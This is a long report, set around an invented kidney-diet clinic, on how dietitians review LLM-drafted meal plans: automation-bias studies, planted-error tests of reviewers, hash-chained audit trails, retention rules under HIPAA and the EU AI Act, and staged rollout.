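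By the same formula, a better model might help less than expected if reviewers become less watchful. If an upgrade halved the error rate to 3% and the detection rate stayed at 35%, the number of faulty drafts reaching patients would fall from 19.5 to 9.75 a week. But if the dietitians relaxed because they saw fewer errors, and their detection rate fell to 25%, 11.25 faulty drafts a week would reach patients. The upgrade would still be worthwhile, but some of the gain would be lost.

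An overall detection rate can look acceptable even when reviewers miss most of the serious errors. Suppose 20 of the 30 faulty drafts each week have a wrong calorie total, which the dietitians catch 90% of the time, and the other 10 don't account for a patient's warfarin, which they catch 25% of the time. The overall detection rate is 68%, but 7.5 of the 9.5 faulty drafts that reach patients each week have the warfarin error. The clinic should therefore calculate $R$ separately for each serious kind of error.

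### What wrong advice does to trained readers

Researchers studied this problem in radiology before LLMs were common. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

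| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the study can't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without one. Some of the gap could be because the 12 images were harder to rate.

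*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of scans for bulging blood vessels in the brain, found that false AI findings misled inexperienced readers more than very experienced ones. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Only nine readers took part, so this is weak evidence that expertise protects against such errors, but it gives the clinic some reason to insist on dietitians who know kidney disease.

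Qazi and colleagues ran a similar test with an LLM, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians could ignore the recommendations, but about 70% in each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

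Three graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with partly faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly faulty advice.

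These averages understate the difference in the faulty cases, because the second group also received three sound recommendations. If it did as well as the first group on those three cases, its scores on the three faulty ones must have been about 23 points lower to produce the 11.6-point difference in raw scores. Twenty hours of training evidently didn't fully protect the physicians from faulty recommendations. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

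### Is the machine to blame?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also stop looking for the right one. Qazi and colleagues did not present the same wrong advice to anyone as a colleague's, so their trial can't separate the effect of trusting machines from the effect of being misinformed. Dratsch and colleagues don't describe such a comparison in their experiment either.

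Whether a human's advice would have misled the dietitian just as much as the AI's doesn't change how many errors reach patients. It does matter for choosing a remedy, and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that uniform suspicion of AI is the wrong one. The invented clinic's numbers support their argument. Of its 500 weekly drafts, 470 are sound. If general distrust led the dietitians to make harmful or pointless changes to 10% of those, that would affect 47 drafts a week, more than the 30 that were faulty to begin with.

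There is also good evidence that working with AI can make clinicians more accurate. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 US physicians on up to six written cases in an hour. In two groups, the physician and GPT-4 each analysed the case, then GPT-4 compared the two analyses and criticised both. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, those who gave their own answer first averaged 82%, and those who used only conventional resources averaged 75%.

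That 75% comes from the first answers of the group that consulted the AI second, so part of this group's improvement may have come from reviewing the case again. No group reviewed the case a second time without AI.

An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary access to GPT-4. Physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92% (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the structured way of working. Their participants also had more experience with generative AI, which may explain some of the difference.

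Other trials had similar results. Mitchell's *Better Together* (2025) reports a trial in which physicians with a chatbot spent more time on cases and made safer decisions than colleagues without one. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. He considers the evidence that relying on AI impairs clinicians weaker, because it comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

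These results are compatible with those of Biro and Qazi. Everett and colleagues measured the average effect of advice that was usually good, whereas Qazi and colleagues measured the effect of planting errors in half the cases. For example, if sound advice raises a reviewer's score by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 25, the advice helps on average as long as less than about 29% of it is wrong. With 6% wrong, the average gain is nearly 8 points.

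In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians assessed each case themselves before consulting the AI. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps then rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%. The invented clinic could likewise produce better plans overall while harming a few patients whom a dietitian working alone would have kept safe. It should accept that the tool helps overall and focus its checks on the drafts and errors most likely to hurt someone.

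One real-world trial suggests that clinicians don't simply copy an LLM's output. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. But those physicians wrote their own notes after a consultation. Copying is much easier for a dietitian reviewing a draft, who starts with a finished plan and can approve it unchanged.

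### What is known about dietitians

No published study appears to have measured how many faulty drafts dietitians catch. Studies in which dietitians rated AI-written plans give some indirect evidence.

*Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans* (Kulu, Süzen and colleagues, 2026) examines diet plans for phenylketonuria, a condition in which numbers matter as much as they do in kidney disease. People with phenylketonuria cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein, and a build-up of it damages the brain. In February 2026 the researchers had ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash write 48 one-day plans for eight invented patients. Half of the prompts gave only basic details, and the other half also specified the patient's energy needs, phenylalanine limit and other requirements. Three specialist dietitians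 rated each plan on 25 items without knowing which model or prompt had produced it.

The dietitians rated plans from the detailed prompts higher, at 3.34 out of 5 compared with 3.20. Yet the average phenylalanine error was almost the same, at 36.6% and 36.9% of the prescribed amount. All six plans for a woman in the first trimester of pregnancy exceeded her limit, at a stage when too much phenylalanine can harm the fetus. The dietitians also agreed poorly with each other, and the reliability of a single dietitian's rating was 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement.

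The ratings show that a plan can look more suitable to a specialist without being any closer to the prescription. They don't show that the dietitians would have approved the dangerous plans, because the researchers asked only for ratings, not for a decision.

The dietitians in Çalık and colleagues' study of polycystic ovary syndrome agreed better when they used a checklist of eight red flags. Across 24 plans, both dietitians raised the same 53 flags, and one or the other raised 19 more. On average, then, each dietitian raised about 85% of the flags that the other raised. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of the real problems they caught, because both could have missed the same problem and some of the 19 flags may have been false alarms.

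One of the flags marked "masked low-energy" plans, which contain far fewer calories than declared. Nobody could have applied this flag from the text of the plan alone, because it depends on a total that software calculates.

### Showing calculated nutrients

These two studies are a good reason to put calculated nutrients beside the draft. Doing so also addresses the worry that dietitians will distrust every part of the draft equally, because it directs their attention to the one number that is wrong.

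Calculated totals don't help the dietitian catch errors that aren't numerical, such as a medicine missing from the record, and a screen without warnings may be too reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking. The invented clinic could reduce this risk by listing what the software did not check, for example "vitamin K: usual intake unknown", instead of showing a green tick.

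### Warnings from other models, and explanations

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on its average rating from three LLMs of different families. The reported gain from adding these signals was 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

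This is the most direct evidence here that changing the screen can help when advice is wrong. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one worked. People had also planted the errors, and other LLMs may spot planted errors more easily than natural mistakes that fall in a shared blind spot. The clinic should test such a light on errors its own tool has produced.

Explanations can help or mislead, depending on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not significantly change accuracy.

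The contrast was sharper when the model's main answer was wrong. Radiologists followed it about 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning, but 63% to 80% of the time when it came first in a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes people less likely to think of anything outside it. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format. Radiologists who saw a single answer with little or no explanation also followed wrong advice only 25% to 31% of the time, so the lower rate may not be due to the reasoning.

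A supplier whose tool offers two or three plans has a stronger case that the tool falls outside FDA's device rules, but a dietitian may then pick the best of those plans even though they all ignore the patient's warfarin. Such a tool should first show the restrictions that apply to every plan.

### Forming a view before seeing the draft

Everett and colleagues' trial gives little support to having the dietitian decide what the patient needs before seeing the draft, as a way to keep it from influencing her. Overall scores did not differ significantly between physicians who answered first and those who saw the AI's analysis first, although the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which suggestions helped physicians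 more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards.

Neither result settles the question for the clinic, because forming a view before reading the draft would help most when the draft is wrong, and Everett and colleagues did not plant errors. Writing a full plan first would take the dietitian about 20 minutes and remove the reason for having the tool. She could instead spend 30 seconds noting the patient's potassium limit, calorie range and any medicine that affects food, which would take two and a half hours for the clinic's 300 full reviews a week. The software could then compare the draft with her limits.

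The dietitian's view can influence the model too. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not, although the researchers had told the model to disregard them. If the clinic uses an LLM to screen drafts, the LLM should finish before it receives the dietitian's verdict. Otherwise, its agreement will be weak evidence that her verdict is right.

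### Shorter queues

Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, so the dietitians might catch more errors if they reviewed 25 drafts in three short sessions instead of one long one. This would be easy to try, but the physicians in Biro's study missed about two-thirds of the errors in a queue of only 18, so short sessions alone are unlikely to be enough.

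The clinic would also struggle to show that shorter sessions worked. If they raised the share of errors reviewers caught from 50% to 60%, the clinic would need about 385 known errors under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For a rise from 40% to 70%, it would need only about 40 under each. A small clinic can therefore detect a large improvement but would have to pool its results with other clinics to detect a modest one.

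### Planted errors

To measure its detection rate, the clinic needs drafts that it knows to be faulty. It can plant them by adding drafts with deliberate errors to the normal queue and counting how many the dietitians correct. With $n$ planted errors and a detection rate of $d$, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$1.96\sqrt{\dfrac{d(1-d)}{n}}$

If the dietitians catch 25 of 50 planted errors, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/50}$, or about 14 percentage points. Their true catch rate is probably between 36% and 64%, so between 11 and 19 of the clinic's 30 faulty drafts reach patients each week. Planting 200 errors would halve the margin to about 7 points.

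Fifty planted errors are too few to compare individual dietitians. Each of the four would see only 12 or 13, giving a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so the clinic could easily criticise someone for bad luck. Because small samples are so imprecise, the clinic should also plant more of the errors it fears most, such as recommendations that ignore a patient's warfarin, instead of spreading 50 across ten kinds.

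The clinic should plant as few errors at a time as it can while still getting a useful measurement. Planting five a week would give it 50 in ten weeks, add about 20 minutes of reviewing a week, and raise the share of faulty drafts from 6% to about 7%. Planting all 50 in one week would raise that share to nearly 15%. The dietitians would notice and read more carefully, so the result would overstate how many errors they normally catch.

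Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble the tool's real mistakes. Rejected drafts are the easiest source, but they contain only errors that a reviewer caught, so a test built from them would overstate the detection rate. The clinic should add errors that reviewers missed but that a second check of approved plans or a patient's complaint later revealed.

A planted error counts as caught only if the dietitian removes the danger or rejects the draft, since the physicians in Biro's study often edited a reply without fixing the error. The clinic also has to count the sound drafts that dietitians reject or make worse, because a dietitian who rejected every draft would have a perfect detection rate.

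A draft with a planted error could injure someone if it reached a patient. The safest method is to use invented patients with no address or portal account, and software that blocks the draft whatever the dietitian decides. Dietitians who know their patients may recognise an invented one, so the clinic could present these cases as new referrals. It should tell the dietitians in advance that the queue will contain planted errors, without saying when, and show them each error as soon as they decide on the draft.

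According to RSNA, Dratsch has suggested that people rely less on automation when they feel accountable for their decisions. Planted errors could make dietitians feel more accountable, but using them to punish dietitians would give the clinic a reason to hide bad results. If three of the four dietitians miss the same warfarin error, the most likely cause is the screen or the time allowed, and the clinic should change those and plant the error again.

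## Building an audit trail that can reconstruct a recommendation

Some dangerous plans will get past the dietitians however well the invented clinic arranges their work. When the clinic learns of one, it has to find out what went wrong and which other patients have a plan with the same fault. It can do this only if its software recorded the right facts at the time.

### Two records

Most clinics already have an access log of who opened which patient's record and when. A clinic with a recommendation tool needs a second log of how each recommendation was made, including the data the tool read, the model that wrote the draft and the changes the dietitian made. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that the logs in health record systems do not capture the use of AI models.

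If a receptionist at the clinic opens a neighbour's laboratory results, the access log shows it but the recommendation record does not, because nobody requested a recommendation. If a patient on warfarin has a serious bleed, the access log shows that a dietitian opened the chart that morning, but not which INR result the tool used or whether she changed its draft.

FHIR, the health data standard NutriOrion writes its plans in, has a format for each record. An AuditEvent records who did what, where, when and why, and a Provenance records how a piece of data reached its current state. *Resource AuditEvent*, a page by FHIR's maintainer HL7, acknowledges that the two overlap. At the invented clinic, the health record system would write an AuditEvent when it released a potassium result to the tool, and the tool would write a Provenance when it saved the plan that used the result.

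### A full entry for the invented patient

Suppose the patient who has kidney disease and type 2 diabetes and takes warfarin gets a new plan on 2 March 2027. The patient's potassium had fallen to 4.6 mmol/L by January. The clinic's rule, also invented, allows patients 3 grams of potassium a day if their last result was below 5.0 mmol/L, and 2 grams otherwise. The table shows the recommendation record.

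| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | R-20618 |
| Time | Request at 10:14:07, draft complete at 10:14:31 |
| User | Dietitian 3, own login, current care relationship |
| Patient | Internal reference P-2217 |
| Input data and versions | Potassium 4.6 mmol/L, blood drawn 12 January. INR 2.5, blood drawn 23 February. Medicine list version 14, with warfarin, confirmed 24 February. All copied from the health record on 1 March at 02:00 |
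| Limit applied | Potassium 3 g a day, from clinic rule 4 |
| Retrieved sources | Kidney diet guideline, 2025 edition, passages 12 and 31. Food database, February 2027 release |
| Prompt | Template version 9 |
| Model and settings | Model K, release of 11 January 2027, temperature 0.2 |
| Draft | Version 1, full text |
| Automatic checks | Potassium: passed, highest day 2.9 g. Age of potassium result: passed, 49 days. Vitamin K: passed, close to usual intake |
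| Review | Opened at 10:31:02. Screen showed potassium 4.6, 49 days old. Thursday's lentil soup replaced with rice noodles. Approved at 10:35:40 |
| Patient's copy | Version 2, full text, sent at 10:36:05, opened at 18:20 |

The entry needs the model's exact release, because a host may replace a model without changing its name. It also needs settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. The clinic has to keep the draft itself too, because it can't count on recreating the draft by repeating the request, even with the release and settings on file. Çalık and colleagues got quite different plans from most of their chatbots when they repeated requests, and the host may have retired the model by the time the clinic tries.

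The dates of the input data matter as much as the values. A laboratory result has three dates: when the blood was drawn, when the result reached the health record and when the tool copied it. In *TumorBoard*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a decision-support system for brain tumours that records the time of an event separately from the time of its documentation. When a laboratory amends a result, the system marks the old one as superseded without deleting it, so an investigator can still see which result the software had on a given day. They tested the system on 360 benchmark cases, not in a clinic, but a diet tool could handle dates the same way.

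### Tracing a potassium error

On 16 March, a routine blood test shows that the patient's potassium has risen to 6.3, which is dangerously high. The clinic's physician treats the patient and asks whether the diet plan contributed. An investigator at the clinic works backwards from the patient's copy:

1. The plan on the patient's phone matches version 2 in the log, so the patient received what the dietitian approved.
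2. The dietitian's one edit replaced lentils, which are high in potassium, with rice noodles. The fault was therefore already in the draft.
3. The potassium check passed because the highest day had 2.9 grams against a limit of 3. The software had added up the potassium correctly, so the investigator turns to the limit.
4. The limit came from the result of 4.6 on 12 January.
5. The health record contains a newer result of 5.8, which arrived on 1 March at 16:42, more than 17 hours before the dietitian requested the plan. Under the clinic's rule, it would have lowered the limit to 2 grams.
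6. The tool was working from a copy of the health record made on 1 March at 02:00. The server's log shows that the next night's copy failed.

The tool's safeguard holds any draft for a patient with no potassium result from the past three months, but it did not help here because this patient had a result that was 49 days old. A better check would search the health record for a newer result just before the tool writes the draft and again before the dietitian approves it.

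The access log shows that the dietitian did not open the laboratory page during her review. Her screen showed only the January result, so she had no reason to suspect there was a newer one. Together, the two records suggest that the main causes were the failed copy and the design of the screen, which is relevant if someone proposes to discipline her.

The investigator can then search for other drafts with the same fault. Suppose six of the clinic's about 100 drafts from that Tuesday used a result when a newer one was available. The clinic can call those six patients the same afternoon. Without the dates in the log, someone would have to compare all 100 drafts with the health record by hand.

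None of this proves that the plan raised the patient's potassium. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) caution that a trail establishes the order of events but not that one caused another. The patient might have ignored the plan, started using a salt substitute or begun a new medicine, so the clinic still has to ask what they ate.

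### Detecting changes with a hash chain

An audit trail is weak evidence if someone could have changed it after the injury. A supplier facing a lawsuit might want the log to show that its tool read the newer potassium result. Ojewale and colleagues propose a hash chain, which makes such changes detectable.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same fingerprint is impractical. Ojewale and colleagues use a standard function called SHA-256. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $h_{i-1}$ is the fingerprint of the entry before it, the new fingerprint is

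$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two texts. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed word, "GENESIS". The table shows three entries with made-up fingerprints, shortened from the 64 characters in which SHA-256 fingerprints are usually written.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool reads potassium 4.6 | GENESIS | 3f1a |
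| 2 | Model writes draft | 3f1a | c07e |
| 3 | Dietitian approves version 2 | c07e | 91b4 |

If someone changes 4.6 to 5.8 in the first entry, an auditor who recalculates the entry's fingerprint will get something other than 3f1a and know that the entry has changed. If whoever changed the entry also replaces its stored fingerprint, the new one won't match the copy in entry 2. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle of the log breaks the chain in the same way.

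The chain also prevents anyone from adding to an old entry. The patient opened the plan at 18:20, hours after the software recorded the approval, so that event needs a new entry with the same recommendation number. The full record of R-20618 therefore consists of several chained entries.

However, a person who controls the whole log can change one entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. An ordinary computer could do this for six years of the clinic's log in about a minute, and the new chain would pass every check. To detect this, the clinic can send the latest fingerprint to an outside party each evening. The supplier can't change the outside party's copy, so a rewritten chain wouldn't match it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest outside timestamping services for this purpose, and digital signatures to show which organisation wrote each entry.

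The clinic also needs the outside copy to detect entries missing from the end of the log. A chain that has lost its last five entries is still valid, so recalculating it will not reveal the loss, although Ojewale and colleagues describe recalculation as a way to confirm that nobody has cut the log short. If the clinic sends fingerprints out only once a day, someone could still remove or rewrite entries made since the last fingerprint without being detected.

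### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain protects only the entries written to it. If the tool sends a plan to a patient without logging it, the chain has no gap. The chain also preserves entries that were false when recorded, such as an approval under a colleague's login or a timestamp from a server whose clock was wrong.

Omissions are easier to notice when two systems record the same event. *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* is a profile, or set of detailed rules, for using AuditEvent. It comes from IHE, an organisation that works on getting health software from different makers to exchange data. Under the profile, the system that requests data and the system that supplies it each record the exchange. If the tool at the invented clinic recorded 498 requests to the model in a week and the host's bill listed 500, someone would have to find the other two. HL7 also expects duplicate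 entries and treats missing or conflicting ones as a sign of a problem.

The order in which software writes log entries also matters. Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a system that creates a record as soon as a request to the model begins and adds the output later, so a request that crashes halfway still leaves a trace. They also recommend that recording never delay the model or the care that follows. This makes sense for an alarm in intensive care, but a few seconds' delay is acceptable for a weekly menu. The invented clinic's software could refuse to send a plan until it has confirmed that the approval is stored in the log.

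An audit log inside the clinic's tool cannot capture advice that staff get outside it. If a dietitian asks a consumer chatbot on her own phone whether starfruit is safe, the clinic's log contains only the edit she makes afterwards. Noori and colleagues list this gap among MedLog's limitations and warn that analyses of its records may understate how much staff use AI.

### Standards and proposals for AI records

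AuditEvent and Provenance were not designed for LLMs, so HL7 is writing a guide on how to use FHIR for data that AI has produced or changed. The guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, requires every such item to carry the code AIAST as a label. A Provenance is optional, but it can link the output to the model's version, the prompt, the patient data that the model received and the person who checked the result. One of the guide's examples includes a care plan with an AI system as author and a human as verifier, which is close to what the invented clinic needs.

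The label alone doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result, so a plan that a dietitian skimmed and one that she rebuilt would carry the same code. The clinic should require the Provenance in its contract. The guide is also new, since HL7 had published only a draft for ballot in January 2026. The IHE profile is further along, but IHE still classes it as a trial version.

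Both formats mostly concern single events in patient care. Ojewale and colleagues also want a log of decisions about the tool itself. Their design records who approved a model for use, what tests supported the approval, who changed a prompt template and who allowed an exception to the usual controls. It also records each decision's owner, reason and scope, such as "adult patients only". Such a record could have settled whether the eating disorders association NEDA had agreed to let its chatbot Tessa generate new answers. At the invented clinic, it would show who accepted Model K's January release and whether anyone had tested it on kidney patients first.

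Ojewale and colleagues have written working code for their design but do not report that any hospital has used it. They illustrate it with a fictional health system where an LLM drafts visit notes. After several months, the safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results. To investigate, it needs to know which version of the LLM was running at each visit, how the LLM's instructions had changed and how often clinicians accepted drafts almost unedited. These details are often spread across suppliers' documents, configuration files and emails.

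MedLog has had more practical use. It creates a record for each call to a model, with nine fields: a header, the model, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, internal artifacts such as retrieved passages, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback. It has no separate field for a reviewer's edits, so the clinic would have to store them under outcomes or feedback. A system like NutriOrion, which divides its work among ten agents, would create at least ten records for one plan. MedLog links these records with a shared number, although Noori and colleagues say future work should still demonstrate it with agents.

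The clinic could combine these designs, using AuditEvent for access, Provenance for each recommendation, a hash chain over both, and Ojewale and colleagues' decision records for changes to the tool. A small clinic will not build this itself, so it should ask suppliers to show it a complete entry for a test patient. If the entry lacks the version of the medicine list or the text the dietitian deleted, the clinic will not be able to reconstruct a recommendation later.

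### What logs have shown in practice

Noori and colleagues used MedLog in four places. The results from one of them, an intensive care unit in Bern, closely resemble the hypothetical potassium error. The unit was testing BEACON, an AI system that warns of failing circulation or breathing. Over about three months, MedLog collected 223,840 records from 212 patients.

In the records, BEACON's risk estimates fell as laboratory results aged. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average estimated risk was 0.18 when the last blood test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily have taken the lower number as good news. Noori and colleagues think BEACON's estimates partly relied on recent testing as a sign that staff were worried about a patient.

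BEACON's developers anticipated this problem and tested for it but found only a minor effect. Their test excluded moments when certain measurements were missing, which is when the results were likely to be oldest. BEACON is not an LLM and doesn't give diet advice, so the size of the effect can't be applied to the clinic's tool. But nobody at the bedside had noticed the problem, which is why the log should record the age of each input.

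In San Diego, MedLog recorded 3,766 answers from an LLM that helped a hospital report on its sepsis care. The hospital's software sent the LLM the same question several times, and the answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 98.9% on whether a patient had refused treatment, which the notes usually state outright, but 86.4% on whether the patient had an infection, which takes interpretation. The log can show which questions the LLM answers inconsistently, although consistent answers may still be wrong.

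Logs can also show what staff do with AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) used health record access logs to study how 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. From October 2023 to August 2024, patients sent more than 55,000 messages, and staff used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, as the health system improved the tool's instructions.

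According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, "used" means that someone clicked "Start with Draft" when the software showed a draft. Readers therefore can't tell from the usage figure how much of the draft stayed in the reply, or whether staff ignored the other 80% of drafts because they were wrong, too long or in the way. A recommendation record with both the draft and the final version would show how much was kept, and requiring a reason for each rejection would help explain why staff ignored the rest.

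Staff took a median of 331 seconds to reply when they started from a draft and 355 seconds when they started from scratch, a difference of about 7%. But staff chose when to use a draft and may have done so for easier messages. The tool also wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that got no reply, which gave staff more to read. The invented clinic avoids most of this waste because its tool drafts a plan only when a dietitian requests one.

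### Logging duties and the six-year question

HIPAA's Security Rule requires the clinic to have hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic PHI. HHS also requires procedures to "regularly review records of information system activity, such as audit logs". The rule doesn't define "regularly" or list the fields a log must contain. A clinic could probably comply with an access log alone, even if it couldn't tell which potassium result its tool had used.

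Interpretations of the Security Rule differ on how long the clinic must keep its logs. The rule requires the clinic to keep its security policies for six years, along with written records of any action, activity or assessment that the rule requires it to document. On a broad reading, a log is a required record of activity, so the clinic must keep every entry for six years. On a narrow reading, the rule requires the clinic to have a working logging system and to document its log reviews, so the six years apply to the logging policy and the review notes but not to the raw entries.

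The narrow reading seems to fit the text better, because the rule deals with recording system activity and with written documentation in separate provisions. But a clinic that relied on that reading might have trouble proving that its reviews were genuine after deleting the log entries. Patients may also sue years after an injury, and the log could be the clinic's best evidence. Whichever reading is right, the invented clinic could reasonably keep its recommendation records for six years, and longer if state law or a pending claim requires it.

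In the EU, providers must build high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout the system's lifetime. These records must help identify risks and let the provider and the clinic monitor how the system works. The AI Act specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so the provider of a kidney-diet tool would have to work out which fields to log for these purposes. These duties begin in August 2028 for AI in medical devices, as Cooley explains.

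Both the provider and the clinic must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for diet advice. If a patient received a faulty plan in March, became ill in June and complained in November, a clinic that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the entry in September. However, under EU data protection law, the clinic may not keep personal data longer than it needs to, so it should record its reason for choosing a longer period, such as the time limit for legal claims.

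### Full text, references and the cost of reading

The clinic could store the full text of everything, including each prompt, every retrieved passage and both versions of the plan. If this came to 30 kilobytes for each recommendation, six years of the log would take up

$500 \times 52 \times 6 \times 30 \text{ KB} \approx 4.7 \text{ GB}$

which would fit easily on a phone. Storage cost is thus no reason to leave anything out, at least for a clinic of this size. The BEACON pilot created more records in three months than the clinic would create recommendations in six years.

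Privacy is a better reason, because most log entries are PHI and a full-text log gathers 156,000 sets of diagnoses, medicines and laboratory results in one place. IHE recommends a minimal entry wherever possible, with identifiers instead of names and search terms instead of search results. An investigator with the right permissions can look up the rest. Someone who steals only the log learns much less, though they could still see that patient P-2217 attends a kidney clinic. Ojewale and colleagues also prefer descriptions of events to raw text.

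Minimal log entries work only if the originals still exist. IHE suggests that an investigator can repeat an old search and adjust for its date. That may be possible in a health record that keeps past versions, but the tool's search index changes whenever someone adds a guideline or updates the food database. A search in November might return different passages from those the model received in March. The clinic therefore has to keep old guideline editions and database releases, or copy the retrieved passages into the log.

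For the invented clinic, a mixture of references and full text seems best. The log can refer to laboratory results, guideline passages and prompt templates by version, because the clinic can store each of them once and the software can rebuild the prompt from them. The clinic needs to keep the full text of the draft and the approved plan, but it can put both in a separate, encrypted store and keep only their fingerprints in the chained entry. When a rejected draft's retention period ends, the clinic can then delete it without breaking the chain.

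Fingerprints do not hide short or predictable texts. Anyone with a list of the clinic's 4,000 patient numbers can calculate the fingerprint of each and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the software can add a long random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint, store that value with the text, and delete the two together.

Noori and colleagues suggest that if the health record holds the AI outputs and the log holds only references to them, patients would not have a right under HIPAA to copy the log. This is probably true of technical details such as server numbers, but not of a draft that a dietitian read while deciding what to recommend.

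Reading the log takes far more work than storing it. At two minutes an entry, a person would need almost 17 hours to read one week's 500 entries, about half the time that the dietitians spend reviewing the drafts. The clinic should have software search every entry for known problems, such as a newer laboratory result that the tool did not use or a plan with no recorded approval. Someone could then read 20 randomly chosen entries a week in full, which would take about 40 minutes and might reveal problems that nobody had written a search for. IHE's profile treats reading the log as an event to record, so the clinic can also check who has read it.

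The log also records how long staff spend on each review, such as the 4 minutes 38 seconds the dietitian spent on the plan of 2 March. A manager could use these times to rank the dietitians or press them to work faster. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not be used to justify surveillance of workers. The clinic still needs the times, because a run of 20-second approvals suggests that reviews have become superficial. It could let managers see the times for the team as a whole and open one person's entries only to investigate a particular plan.

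## Testing in the clinic, starting use and monitoring

The invented clinic can use an audit trail to explain a dangerous plan after a patient has received it, but testing in stages can reveal many of the faults behind such plans while few or no patients depend on the tool. The clinic starts in a test environment with no link to live records. Silent running then adds current patient data, a supervised pilot adds reviewers and patients, and wider use adds the full workload. The limits in the table are examples.

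| Stage | Entry condition | Measurements | Who decides to move on | What sends the tool back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Signed contracts and a written list of the patients the tool may serve | Nutrient totals, drug conflicts, holds for missing data, attempts to open forbidden records | Lead dietitian and privacy officer | A dangerous draft that the automatic checks should have stopped (back to the supplier) |
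| Silent running | The tool passes every planned hard case | Serious errors per draft, age of laboratory results, failed requests, missing log entries | Lead dietitian and physician | Outdated data or another patient's data in a draft (back to the test environment) |
| Supervised pilot, 50 drafts a week | Dietitians have read 300 silent drafts and know which errors to expect | Detection rate, minutes per review, errors left after approval, complaints | Clinical director, with a veto for the lead dietitian | Two serious errors of the same kind in approved plans (back to silent running) |
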